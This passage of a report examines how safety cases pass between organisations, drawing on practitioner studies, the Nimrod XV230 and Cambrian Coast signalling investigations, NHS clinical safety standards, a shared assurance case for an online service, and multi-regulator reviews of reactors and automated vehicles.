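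Stålhane and Myklebust suggest adding a "negative safety case", which starts from the claim that the system is unsafe if certain things happen. No standard requires one, but they think it would help people plan maintenance and use the system in new environments. For the pump, it might begin with "The pump is unsafe if staff cannot hear its alarm." An unexplained defeater can look like an admission of fault, but a buyer would probably read this sentence as a warning and check whether staff can hear the alarm in the side rooms.

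### Vocabulary, changes and secrecy

Several of the difficulties that practitioners describe, including language, get worse when a safety case leaves the organisation that wrote it. Stålhane and Myklebust learned from their interviews that authors should use the readers' vocabulary throughout. This is sensible advice for a document with one kind of reader, but their list of outside readers includes customers, suppliers, assessors, certification bodies, public authorities and the public, and no author can use the vocabulary of all of them at once. One solution is to write separate summaries for different readers.

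Changes to the system also cause difficulty. Only eight of the 17 companies said they kept a record of which parts of the product each part of the safety case depends on. Without such a record, engineers who change a speaker may not notice that they have undermined a claim about an alarm. The problem is harder for large systems, because their safety cases depend on the safety cases of their parts, which other organisations often control. Stålhane and Myklebust say the people responsible for the main safety case need to hear about every such change, and admit that it is difficult to keep all the documents up to date.

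Companies can also produce different safety cases from similar starting points, because they analyse safety differently, identify different dangerous events, and may reach different conclusions about what is acceptable. None of the interviewees could say which way of breaking a claim into smaller claims was right. A buyer comparing two suppliers' safety cases therefore cannot assume that a danger missing from one is absent from that supplier's product.

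Conditions of use came up in only a few of these interviews, and Stålhane and Myklebust left them out of their paper to concentrate on the safety case itself. The conditions are what a receiving organisation most needs to get right, but this study of 17 companies provides no evidence on how well companies handle them.

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study said that many industries are too sensitive to publish real safety cases, which makes it harder for newcomers to learn how to write a good one. Four of the nine participants called for people to share more examples, standards and patterns. The lack of examples also limits readers, because someone who has seen only one safety case has nothing to compare it with.

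### Expert opinion in NASA's 2017 report

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017) made the most systematic use of expert opinion in a report for NASA, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*. They studied published examples and interviewed experts to check seven claims that supporters make for assurance cases. According to the summary in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (Winstead, 2025), their verdicts were mostly favourable. They thought it easy to substantiate the claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. The claims about allocating responsibility and showing due diligence also appeared well founded. They gave only a "maybe" to the claim that assurance cases are an efficient route to certification, and only for organisations with experience of them.

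The most important conclusion for shared documents is that assurance cases organise information better than conventional methods, but the rigour they often need makes them less accessible. For example, a claim about a pump's alarm has to state the type of room, the staffing, the alarm volume and the test conditions to satisfy an assessor. A nurse looking for what to do when the alarm sounds may give up before the end of the sentence. Rewriting cannot entirely remove this conflict, because the assessor needs the details that slow the nurse down.

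The two participants in Cheng and colleagues' study with the most experience of safety cases valued them for systems that no regulation covers yet. In their NASA report, Rinehart and colleagues similarly found the claim about modern certification best supported for complex and innovative systems. Winstead, an engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, offers a similar rule of thumb that fixed checklists are preferable for simple designs, familiar technology and limited consequences, and that assurance cases are necessary for the rest.

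All of this evidence is still opinion. Habli and colleagues object that the NASA report relies entirely on published literature and on what people said about their own work, and that the literature contains very little systematic measurement. The verdict that assurance cases succeed where they are suitable is based partly on a consensus of experts. It would have been useful to include experts who had tried the method and given it up, since agreement among its users is to be expected.

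Such findings can also seem stronger than they are when other people cite them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which proposes safety cases for advanced AI models, cites the NASA report for the statement that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but acknowledges in the same sentence that there is little empirical evidence of this. The wording is careful, but a policymaker who remembers only the first half will mistake practitioners' opinions for evidence that safety cases work.

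### Readers whom researchers seldom ask

These studies include few regulators. Cheng and colleagues interviewed two assessors. They invited 45 people they knew personally or who had attended conferences and workshops on software safety, and nine agreed. People who dislike safety cases are less likely to attend such events or agree to an hour-long interview.

Stålhane and Myklebust reached more reviewers, including over 15 assessors and some people from safety authorities. But about half of their experts had held more than one role, and the results are counts of companies, so readers can't separate the assessors' views from those of safety case authors. The interviews were also held in groups, so an assessor who considered his company's safety cases worthless might not have said so in front of colleagues.

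Operators are almost entirely missing from these studies. Stålhane and Myklebust acknowledge as a possible weakness that they interviewed nobody who does practical work on a safety-critical system, such as a software developer or mechanical engineer. Cheng and colleagues' sample also had no equivalent of the ward nurse. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), a thesis that continues the work at the truck maker, extends research on security cases towards hospitals' suppliers by adding interviews about medical products. These interviews covered regulations, requirements and demands for security, which mostly concern people who make a product and seek approval for it.

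Studies that don't interview operators can't establish whether operators know what a safety case assumes they will do. If the pump's manufacturer and regulator both say that the safety case communicates well, they are describing communication with each other. Only ward staff could say whether they know they must stay within earshot of the pump, and they might never have heard of the safety case that relies on them to do so.

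Stålhane and Myklebust, whose project is also preparing a safety case for the public about self-driving buses, have some indirect evidence about lay readers. In an earlier survey, they asked 55 people to define safety and trust. The most common definitions of trust were feeling comfortable (15 answers) and relying on somebody (14). For safety, 14 answers mentioned an objective evaluation and 13 mentioned not being in danger. The researchers conclude that people base trust on feelings or belief and safety on objective evaluation.

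In 11 of the 44 answers about safety, respondents defined it as feeling safe. A bus company could give these readers a rigorous argument about braking distances that answers every question an assessor would ask, but it may still not tell them what they want to know, which might be whether anyone will help if the bus stops in a tunnel.

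## Accident investigations in which a safety case changed hands

Interviews show what people think of safety cases, but accident investigators can also read the safety case, question the organisations that handled it, and compare its argument with what the system did. Two British investigations examined safety cases that had passed between a supplier, a customer and an outside reviewer. One followed a fire on a military aircraft that killed 14 people, and the other followed a signalling failure in Wales that hurt nobody.

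### Errors in the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review of the causes and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage. The crew could not get to that area, which had no fire suppression system.

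The Nimrod's makers introduced the danger in stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In September 2002 new regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, which gave everyone involved a reason to look at the design again. BAE Systems, the successor to the original makers, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence research company, was the independent adviser. They finished the safety case in 2005, a year before the accident.

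The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that the ministry created after the review, describes what was wrong with the result. The safety case contained several false statements about the part of the aircraft where the fire started:

- Equipment there would detect and put out a fire. No such equipment existed.
- The hot-air duct was in use only while the engines started. In fact crews used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning.
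- Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside. The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none.
- A fuel coupling (a joint between pipes) would leak once in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006.

The figure for leaks was far off. At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would take 30 million hours of flying annually. Perhaps the rate applied to each coupling separately. If each aircraft had 300 couplings (a number made up for illustration), 30 leaks a year would still take 100,000 hours of flying, or about 11 aircraft in the air all year round.

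A mechanic who repaired these leaks could have rejected the figure, and any crew member could have corrected the statement about the duct. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, said that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write the safety case and that very few people there knew it existed. According to the manual, only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton, gave full access to the safety case.

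### The Nimrod handover, party by party

The review's summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, sets out what each organisation did.

BAE Systems knew the most about the state of the work. It had left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that work remained, and 30% "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated the risk. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of a fire from the hot-air duct. For many open hazards, the company had written only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, it gave its customer the impression that the job was complete. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified.

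The ministry's project team assumed that BAE Systems had done what it was paid to do. The team had put a relatively junior person in charge, with little supervision, and did not read the company's reports carefully. It accepted the work and then rated the outstanding hazards itself. It rated hazard H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong.

QinetiQ could have caught the problem but had never established its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Its endorsement therefore did not serve as a check, although the ministry's team could easily have taken it as evidence that an expert had reviewed the work.

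All three organisations also believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This made each omission seem harmless, since a reader who already believes an aircraft is safe takes an open hazard for unfinished paperwork and has little reason to ask about it. As Leveson's theory of bias would predict, the conclusion came before the evidence, but the customer and the adviser held it from the start rather than getting it from the author's argument.

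Haddon-Cave also blamed pressures outside the project. The ministry was reorganising and trying to cut the costs of its logistics organisation by 20% in five years, and he thought this had distracted people from keeping aircraft safe to fly. In November 2004, while work on the safety case continued, the same kind of duct ruptured on another Nimrod. He called this a missed "wake up call".

### Haddon-Cave's recommendations and the "risk case"

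Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to keep safety cases, which he later called invaluable, but to change who wrote them and how. He thought they had become long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Consultants who had perhaps never seen the aircraft wrote them in back offices, and long reports helped justify their fees.

He recommended a single, concise case for each type of aircraft, covering its whole life and supported by a single risk register. The regulator and the armed services would write and maintain the case themselves, with front-line operators and maintainers playing a major part. He summed up the qualities he wanted in the acronym SHAPED: succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

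He also proposed a new name, "risk case", and a much shorter definition: "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). He thought that people writing a "safety case" assume the system is safe, while the name "risk case" would direct them to what could go wrong. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had given him similar advice. They thought authors should argue that the risks are under control and point out where more work is needed, since no system is absolutely safe.

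In December 2009 the defence secretary accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In a statement issued that day, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the decision and mentioned the new approach to safety cases among the changes the ministry had agreed to. But the new name for them did not catch on. The Military Aviation Authority still uses "safety case" in its manual and defines it in almost the same words that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace.

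It is unclear why the name "safety case" survived. One possible reason is that contractors and regulators in other industries all used it, so a different term for military aircraft would have caused confusion whenever documents passed between them. Keeping the name probably did little harm. A new one might have changed what the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case looked for, but it would have made little difference to an adviser who did not open the reports.

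The ministry also did not adopt the proposal that the regulator should own the case. Under the current manual, whoever is accountable for the risk to life must use a safety case to show how they manage that risk. This seems wise, because a regulator that owned the argument would have to examine its own work. It is also closer to Lord Cullen's view that a company should first convince itself that its operations are safe.

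Accepting most of the recommendations did not solve the problem quickly. The Military Aviation Authority reports that its later audits found a poor understanding of how to develop a robust safety case, especially for new aircraft. Too often, the safety case was a store of evidence with no argument connecting it. The authority commissioned research on this, which reported in October 2016, ten years after the loss of XV230.

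### A signalling restart in Wales

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast, and since 2011 they have been the British trial of a European signalling system without lineside signals. A computer at the Machynlleth control centre sends each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit by radio, and both appear on the driver's screen. In October 2017 the limits included seven temporary restrictions near level crossings, to give people crossing the track enough time to see a train coming.

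In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) reconstructed what happened next. The computer restarted itself late on 19 October, as it did 10 to 12 times a year as a safe response to situations its programmers had not foreseen. Each restart erased the temporary restrictions from its memory, and a separate subsystem called GEST was supposed to send them again. This time GEST sent nothing, but its screen still displayed all seven restrictions as in force. The signallers were required to check that screen against a printed list before reopening the line, and it showed no sign of a fault.

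The next morning four trains ran without the restrictions. The first three drivers reported nothing. The fourth train passed through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, and its driver then reported a fault.

The signallers' check was an essential part of the safety argument. European requirements called for the highest of four safety integrity levels, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. Ansaldo STS, the supplier, had designed GEST only to the second level and relied on the check to make up the difference. This would work only if the screen was independent of the upload, but one part of the GEST program handled both. When that part stopped, the upload failed and the screen kept displaying old data.

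The risk depended heavily on whether the screen stayed accurate when an upload failed, as some invented figures illustrate. If an upload fails once in a million hours and signallers overlook one failed upload in a thousand, trains run without restrictions once in a billion hours, provided the screen is accurate. But if every failed upload also freezes the screen, signallers can't notice the failure, and trains run without restrictions once in a million hours.

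The argument therefore depended on this independence, but it was lost between documents. Ansaldo's engineers in France turned the system requirements into software requirements for colleagues in Spain, who developed the program. Both documents required the screen to display the current restrictions, but neither required the data to reach the screen by a separate path. One of the three relevant system requirements had no counterpart in the software document. RAIB thinks the team in Spain probably never knew that the two functions had to be separate.

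### What the railway and its assessor relied on

Under EN 50129, the European standard for signalling electronics, GEST should have had a generic product safety case. Ansaldo did not write one and instead covered GEST in the safety case for the control centre. That safety case referred to a GEST safety report, which referred to an analysis of the differences between the Welsh version of GEST and one for a new French high-speed line.

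Ansaldo wrote in the safety report that the French version met its safety requirements, but did not mention that the design was unfinished. The French line later changed to memory that keeps temporary restrictions through a restart, because its signallers had no GEST screen and a check after each restart would have been awkward. The change also happened to remove the danger, but nobody applied it in Wales, where Ansaldo considered it unnecessary because the signallers would check the screen.

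Network Rail, which owns the line, countersigned the safety report. Several groups of experts reviewed parts of the project, but each had a reason not to examine how GEST worked.

| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Why it did not find the flaw in GEST |
|---|---|---|
| SNCF, the French national railway | Ansaldo's safety analysis of the whole French system | It reviewed a different project, before the French design was final |
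| Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor | The Welsh safety case documents | It accepted SNCF's review as proof that somebody had assessed GEST |
| Network Rail's system review panel | The safety case and the assessor's findings | The assessor had closed its objection about GEST |
| Network Rail's expert review groups | Whether the system met operating needs | Their remit did not include a critical assessment of GEST's requirements |
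| The body that checked compliance with European technical rules | The parts of the system that those rules covered | The rules did not cover GEST |

Lloyd's Register Rail noticed that it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST, and raised this as a category 1 comment, its most serious grade. Ansaldo replied that no product safety case existed because SNCF had not asked for one, and supplied a copy of SNCF's review. The review listed five issues with GEST, all closed. The assessor concluded that someone independent had looked at GEST and found nothing significant outstanding, so it closed the comment.

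The assessor had asked for an assessment of a product, but the reply contained comments on a document about a whole railway. RAIB says the assessor could have asked for more evidence or passed the matter to Network Rail's panel. An open comment would have made it more obvious to the panel that GEST had not gone through the standard process.

Hitachi STS, which took over Ansaldo's business, told the investigators that Ansaldo could not have produced a product safety case for GEST because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB did not consider the documents Ansaldo wrote instead an adequate substitute. It concluded that a product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw if Ansaldo had followed the process rigorously. Rigour matters because the Nimrod also had a safety case, which failed to expose the aircraft's flaws.

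RAIB advised assessors to check what another body's review covered, and how thoroughly, before relying on it. It told Network Rail to write down what a client must do when it buys such software, including when it reuses a system that another railway has accepted. It asked Hitachi for a technical fix so that safety after a restart would no longer depend on procedures. The rail regulator closed the last two of RAIB's five recommendations, including the one about this fix, in March 2024 (Stewart, 2024, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*).

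### Records that nobody could find

The investigators could find little of the original design work for GEST. Hitachi's engineers had to reverse engineer the software to learn how their own company's product worked, and then built a replica of the Welsh system in a French laboratory to make it fail. Ansaldo also had no documents showing that anyone had analysed whether a single software failure could make the screen show wrong information. RAIB found a record of a test of the GEST screen, but the test did not cover this possibility.

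Other evidence was lost on the day of the incident when a technician and a support engineer, trying to get the trains running again, deleted the GEST database and let its event log be overwritten. Neither company had told them what to save, and they kept the log that had been useful in the past. RAIB could therefore say only that a corrupted database was the probable cause. Stopping the relevant part of the program in the laboratory reproduced the failure. A corrupted restriction in the database could stop that part, but no surviving record proves that this happened in Wales.

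Gaps like these affect later readers of a safety case as well as investigators. An engineer who wanted to reuse GEST on another line in 2016 would have lacked the same design records and had only Ansaldo's summary of why the product was safe.

### Three kinds of handover failure

Information was withheld mainly in the Nimrod case. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had hidden the number of open hazards, and requiring the company to state that number on the first page might have prevented this. But concealment at a meeting cannot be the whole explanation, because the ministry's team received the company's reports, later worked through the outstanding hazards itself, and still misjudged H73.

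In both cases, organisations assumed that someone else had done the checking. The ministry relied on BAE Systems and QinetiQ, and Network Rail's panel relied on an assessor who relied on SNCF. More reviewers would not necessarily have helped, because each signature gives the next reader another reason to trust the document. Five reviewers who skip a subsystem can therefore create more confidence in it than one who admits to skipping it.

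The Cambrian line is the clearest case of a condition being lost between documents. Careful reading would have caught the Nimrod's open hazards, which BAE Systems had recorded, but the engineers in Spain were working from a document that did not mention the need for a separate data path. The remedy for such an omission is an explicit condition of use that passes from one document to the next.

The investigators' aims also affect this comparison. Haddon-Cave assigned responsibility and criticised ten individuals. RAIB's purpose is not to assign blame, and it did not try to establish exactly how Ansaldo came to overlook the flaw, because the companies had changed their processes so much since then that they would probably have learned little from the answer. RAIB was not looking for deliberate concealment and describes none.

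### What investigations cannot show

Both investigations began because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often handovers fail. Suppose companies hand over 100 safety cases that each contain a serious flaw, and readers catch 95 of the flaws. One of the remaining five might cause an accident. Investigators would then describe a safety case whose readers all missed the flaw, and their report would look much the same if readers had caught none of the 100.

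Investigators also know which accident followed. In 2004, H73 was one hazard on a long list, and nobody knew it would be the one that mattered. Its rating is easier to call obviously wrong after the fire. The criticism that 40% of the hazards were open depends less on hindsight, because anyone who read the reports in 2004 could have seen this. RAIB supported its view of Network Rail's duties with guidance published in 2017, six years after the line's new signalling came into full use. RAIB fairly points out that the relevant parts of the underlying standards had not changed, but Network Rail's staff did not have the guidance to explain those standards to them.

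Claims about what a better safety case would have achieved are harder to test. Haddon-Cave wrote that a competent one would have prevented the loss of XV230, while RAIB said only that the proper process would probably have exposed the flaw in GEST. The evidence for the physical cause of the Nimrod fire is also incomplete, because enemy forces cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems responded to the review that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The company had an interest in saying so, and two outside agencies had confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry.

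Accident investigations leave out the times when reviewing a safety case prevented an accident, because nobody investigates those. If Lloyd's Register Rail had kept its comment open, Ansaldo might have examined GEST again, found the flaw and given the screen its own source of data. The only record would then have been a closed entry in the assessor's list of comments.

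## Routine handovers and designs reviewed by several regulators

Accident reports don't show how common handover failures are, but there are some figures for hospital software in England. The National Health Service (NHS) expects two linked safety cases for each system, one from the manufacturer and one from the hospital, and researchers have counted how often hospitals hold both. A Japanese university kept a more detailed record of one small online service, whose owner, developer, operator and users shared a single assurance case. Nuclear and vehicle regulators face another difficulty, because several authorities may rely on the same argument while bound by different laws.

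### Two safety cases for one hospital system

The NHS standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a health IT system to identify how the system could harm patients, reduce those risks and explain the result in a clinical safety case report. A second standard, DCB0160, requires each organisation that uses the system to do the same for its own setting. Both require a clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, to oversee the work. Every hospital can use the manufacturer's report but must also write its own, as with the generic and specific safety cases of the railways.

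*DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), guidance for NHS organisations, explains that the manufacturer must give its report to the hospital. The report covers the risks the manufacturer found, the protections it built in, and any "transferred" controls, which are conditions of use that the hospital has to meet. For example, the maker of an electronic prescribing system might program a warning about dangerous drug combinations but rely on the hospital to train doctors to act on it. The hospital then adds its own risks, such as several doctors on a ward sharing one login.

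Hospitals also need to send information back to manufacturers. In *Safety Cases for Medical Devices and Health IT*, Sujan, Koornneef and colleagues (2013) proposed that hospitals monitor each system in use and report problems to the manufacturer, and that both sides then revise their safety cases. They describe a hip implant that went on sale in Europe in 2003 without clinical studies. By 2007 surgeons were reporting more and more problems, but the manufacturer, which was interpreting evidence against its own product, blamed poor surgical technique. The British regulator did not issue an alert until 2010, by which time 93,000 patients had received the implant.

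A hospital that buys the hypothetical infusion pump would receive much less safety documentation than one that buys a prescribing system. According to Shahidipour, the DCB standards do not apply to software embedded in a physical device, such as an insulin pump. The device's maker follows ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and does not share the resulting files. It is required to disclose only the remaining risks, in the instructions, manual or labelling.

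Sujan and colleagues had criticised the same secrecy 13 years earlier. In Europe, most devices were certified by private companies paid by the manufacturers they assessed, and confidentiality agreements kept the risk analyses and test reports from clinicians and the public. Access alone would not have solved the problem, because the files contained records but no argument that the device was safe. Inspectors looked mainly at how the manufacturer had managed risk, not at what it had found. A hospital that read the whole file would still have had to work out whether the pump's safety depended on a nurse being within earshot.

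The line between a device and an IT system is also hard to draw. A "smart" infusion pump checks each dose against a drug library, a list of drugs and limits that hospital staff may write and load over the network. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) discusses a national investigation of these pumps, which suggested that the hospitals concerned had not understood who would use the pumps, how the pumps would interact with other IT systems or how they would change existing practice. If a hospital's library uses non-standard drug concentrations, doctors may confuse them. The manufacturer cannot assess that risk because the library does not exist when the pump leaves the factory.

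NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes the current versions, from 2018, as updated to include medical devices. This seems to conflict with Shahidipour's exclusion of the software inside those devices. The review includes a public consultation on whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page.

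### How often hospitals hold both

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital tools each one used and which safety case reports it held (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave a total number of tools, and fewer could say which reports they held. Together, the 178 had 14,747 tools in use, counting a product once for each organisation that used it.

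| Reports the organisation held | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and its own | 1,612 of 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 746 of 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Its own only | 415 of 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 of 8,536 | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because different organisations answered each question. The median organisation held both reports for 25.6% of its tools, compared with 17.3% overall, so organisations with many tools must have tended to do worse. Thirteen organisations, including one with 50 tools, held both reports for every tool they used, while 16 held both for none.

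These figures suggest that much depends on the first handover. An organisation had written its own report about two times in three when it held the manufacturer's, but only about 6% of the time when it did not. This difference does not prove that receiving the manufacturer's report leads an organisation to write its own, because a well-run hospital would probably have both and a badly run one neither. But a hospital is supposed to start from the manufacturer's analysis, and without it the staff would have to work out from the outside how someone else's software can fail.

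Some organisations explained the gaps. One did not ask for the manufacturer's report when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and did not record whether it had arrived. Another had asked, but some suppliers had no such documents or did not understand the standard. Others had decided to assess only new systems and upgrades, or looked at an old system only after a serious incident. Organisations also differed in what they counted. One included only its five core patient record systems, and the totals for hospital trusts ranged from three to 1,115. *Clinical safety of Health IT systems*, Tavistock and Portman's answer to a similar request, reports five systems, one of which would have both reports once deployment was complete.

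Oskrochi and colleagues reject a 2024 argument by a council of clinical safety officers that old systems which had run for years without trouble were likely to carry less risk. Their best example is a widely used calculator of heart disease risk. An error in how one supplier's software mapped medical codes went uncorrected from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people. A wrong risk score is harder to notice than a crashed computer. The organisations behind the Nimrod safety case had made a similar assumption about years of trouble-free operation.

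The study cannot show how many patients the missing reports have put in danger, because the researchers had no data on how complex or widely used each tool was. The figure of more than 10,000 unassured tools in Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* is an extrapolation from the 5,982 reported by organisations that answered every question, and it assumes a similar rate elsewhere. A tool with both reports may still be unsafe. The researchers did not read any of the reports, and they know of hospitals that filled in a template with minimal changes or adopted another organisation's safety case without adapting it. Adopting a safety case unchanged defeats the purpose of DCB0160, because the local conditions are the only part the hospital was supposed to add.

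### An online service with several authors

In hospitals, the manufacturer and the user write separate documents. Kuramitsu (2015), in *Service Dependability with Continuously Revised Assurance Cases by Multiple Stakeholders*, tried having all the parties write a single assurance case for ASPEN, a system that let students write and submit programming exercises through a web browser. A failure would hurt nobody, but it could lose a student's work or interrupt a class. No regulator reviewed the assurance case, so the parties reviewed each other's contributions.

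The case was a GSN diagram in a shared online tool that recorded who had written each element. Anyone could attach a rebuttal to someone else's claim or evidence. If nobody did, everyone counted as having approved it and shared some of the responsibility. The participants called rebuttals "risks", because Kuramitsu thought this would make people more willing to raise them.

| Party | What they wrote or changed | What they challenged |
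|---|---|---|
| Owner: Kuramitsu | The top claim and its assumptions; settled disputes between the others | Joined the user in asking for a help desk |
| Developer: a programmer at a software firm | Claims that ASPEN was available, kept data safe and so on, supported mostly by other people's experience reports from the internet | No recorded rebuttals |
| Operator: an engineer with over ten years' experience of running web services | Claims about detecting failures and preventing them from stopping the service; revisions after real failures | Nine rebuttals to the developer's claims |
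| User: an instructor at another institution | No claims of their own | Asked for a help desk; later demanded the capacity the operator had claimed |

Over two years the parties revised the case 40 times, and it grew from four elements to 134. A one-hour lecture on GSN was enough for all of them to read it, although none had used an assurance case before. Finding evidence was harder because the developer's many tests checked whether functions worked, which had little bearing on whether the service would keep running.

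The most useful disagreements were between the developer and the operator. The developer claimed that students' programs would never be lost, citing as evidence the version-controlled repository that stored them. The operator objected that a disk could fail and that there were no backups. It was too late to change how the system stored data, so the operator agreed to deal with the risk while running the service. The objection also exposed a conflict of interest, since the operator often wanted more evidence than the developer could supply. Kuramitsu doubts they would have agreed without the owner as mediator.

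The operator then made its own claims, and hardly anyone objected. Its argument took two revisions to review, compared with ten for the developer's. The operator claimed, for example, that the service could add servers as demand grew. The operator had never tested this with real traffic, but the owner and the instructor accepted the claim because they trusted an experienced engineer.

The server later crashed during a class. The operator suspected a software bug, and the developer found some that might have caused it. Three weeks passed before the operator realised that traffic had risen faster than servers could be added. The operator then asked the instructor to stop students from logging in all at once. The instructor cited the assurance case and asked for the extra servers promised in it.

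This resulted from an error at the top of the diagram. The shared assumptions described 100 students submitting work from home, with at most five connected at once. A class of about 40 students working together could put eight times that number on the system. Instructors had wanted to use ASPEN in class from the start, so somebody in the group could probably have corrected the assumption. An instructor would not have needed to understand servers, only to realise that the figure of five depended on how classes were taught.

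Kuramitsu concludes that continuous revision got people talking about risks, and the record supports this. The record is weaker evidence that the service became more dependable, because the system's owner designed the method and judged the results, there was no similar service without an assurance case for comparison, and a diagram can grow without improving. The contrast between the two reviews is more informative, because giving every party the right to object produced careful scrutiny only where the reader knew as much about the subject as the author did.

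### One reactor before several regulators

EDF, France's state-owned electricity company, designed a small reactor called NUWARD that it hoped to sell in several countries. In 2022 the French regulator began a joint early review of the design with the Finnish and Czech regulators, and the Polish, Swedish and Dutch regulators joined for a second phase. They examined the same material from EDF on selected topics, including the safety objectives, cooling systems that work without pumps, and the placement of two reactors in one plant.

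The review took place well before any licence application, and each regulator kept its right to decide. It let EDF learn early which national rules would affect the design. Finland, for instance, requires the most important safety functions to work even if one component fails while another is out of service for maintenance. Showing that the plant can survive any single failure would be enough in a country that requires only that, but it would be only part of the argument needed in Finland. Two regulators could therefore agree on every calculation and still reach different conclusions.

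In 2024 EDF decided to rework NUWARD around more proven technology, so findings about particular features of the first design may no longer apply. But what the regulators learned about each other's rules should still be useful for the next reactor.

### Vehicle approvals that other countries must accept

Vehicle regulators have gone further and agreed to accept one another's decisions. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a country that applies one of the agreement's vehicle regulations must recognise approvals that other participating countries grant under that regulation. A carmaker can have a braking system approved in Germany and sell it in Japan without a second approval. The United States is not a party to the agreement and relies on manufacturers to certify their own vehicles.

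This is fairly easy to accept for brakes, because the regulation specifies tests and limits that any competent laboratory would apply in the same way. Automated driving is harder, since no list of tests can cover everything a car may meet on the road. A UN working party therefore required a safety case in the draft regulation on automated driving systems that it approved in January 2026. The manufacturer has to argue that the system is safe, show that its organisation can manage safety, and report on how the vehicles perform in use. The approving authority assesses the argument and has the vehicle tested.

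An authority in another country would then rely on a judgement about an argument it had not read. If the first authority overlooked a missing hazard, the omission would affect every other market that recognised the approval. Network Rail's panel had a similar problem when it relied on an assessor who had mistakenly trusted a French review. Under the 1958 agreement, the second authority can raise a problem with the authority that granted the approval and can stop sales of vehicles that do not conform. But it would usually need evidence of a fault first, and that may come from an accident.

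Recognition also covers only the vehicle. Each country still decides whether its traffic law allows a car to drive itself, and on which roads.

### What each recipient has to supply

In these examples, new readers could understand and use the evidence, analysis and argument structure fairly well. A hospital can use a manufacturer's list of hazards, six regulators can study one set of reactor documents, and an instructor can follow a GSN diagram after an hour's lesson. The judgement of how much risk is acceptable is harder to transfer.

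Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer sets its own policy on what level of risk to accept. The hospital then applies its own criteria. Under the NHS standards, an organisation may accept a risk within a target it set in advance, or a higher risk if it cannot practicably reduce it further and the benefit to patients outweighs it. Two hospitals could therefore read the same report and reasonably disagree. A hospital replacing a failing records system might accept a risky changeover that a hospital with a working system would refuse. Sujan and Habli point out that healthcare has no agreed level of acceptable risk to settle such cases. They doubt that the usual British test, "as low as reasonably practicable", can simply be borrowed from other industries, because a hospital has to treat everyone who needs care on a budget that the government sets.

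The recipient also has to describe local conditions, which hospitals find difficult. For *What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (2018), Habli, White and colleagues held workshops with 34 clinicians and engineers and reviewed the safety case reports for 20 health IT systems in England. They found that clinicians were closely involved and the approach to risk was systematic, but the analysis of hazards needed more depth and clarity. According to Sujan and Habli, the same research found that many organisations struggled to define what their system did and how it fitted into local clinical practice. The person responsible may have had little preparation, as Oskrochi and colleagues report that clinical safety officers typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training, much of it online.

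Legal duties also differ between the organisations that share a safety case, and they can change while the document stays the same. Oskrochi and colleagues describe the DCB standards as legal requirements, but NHS England says that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the present versions, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Parliament has since strengthened the law, which has allowed for standards that organisations must comply with since July 2025, and for standards that also bind IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use these powers. Until then, if a manufacturer fails to hand over its report, the hospital may be in the harder legal position, because the hospital's senior managers are accountable for the systems it uses. An injured patient's lawyers could cite the missing documents against them.

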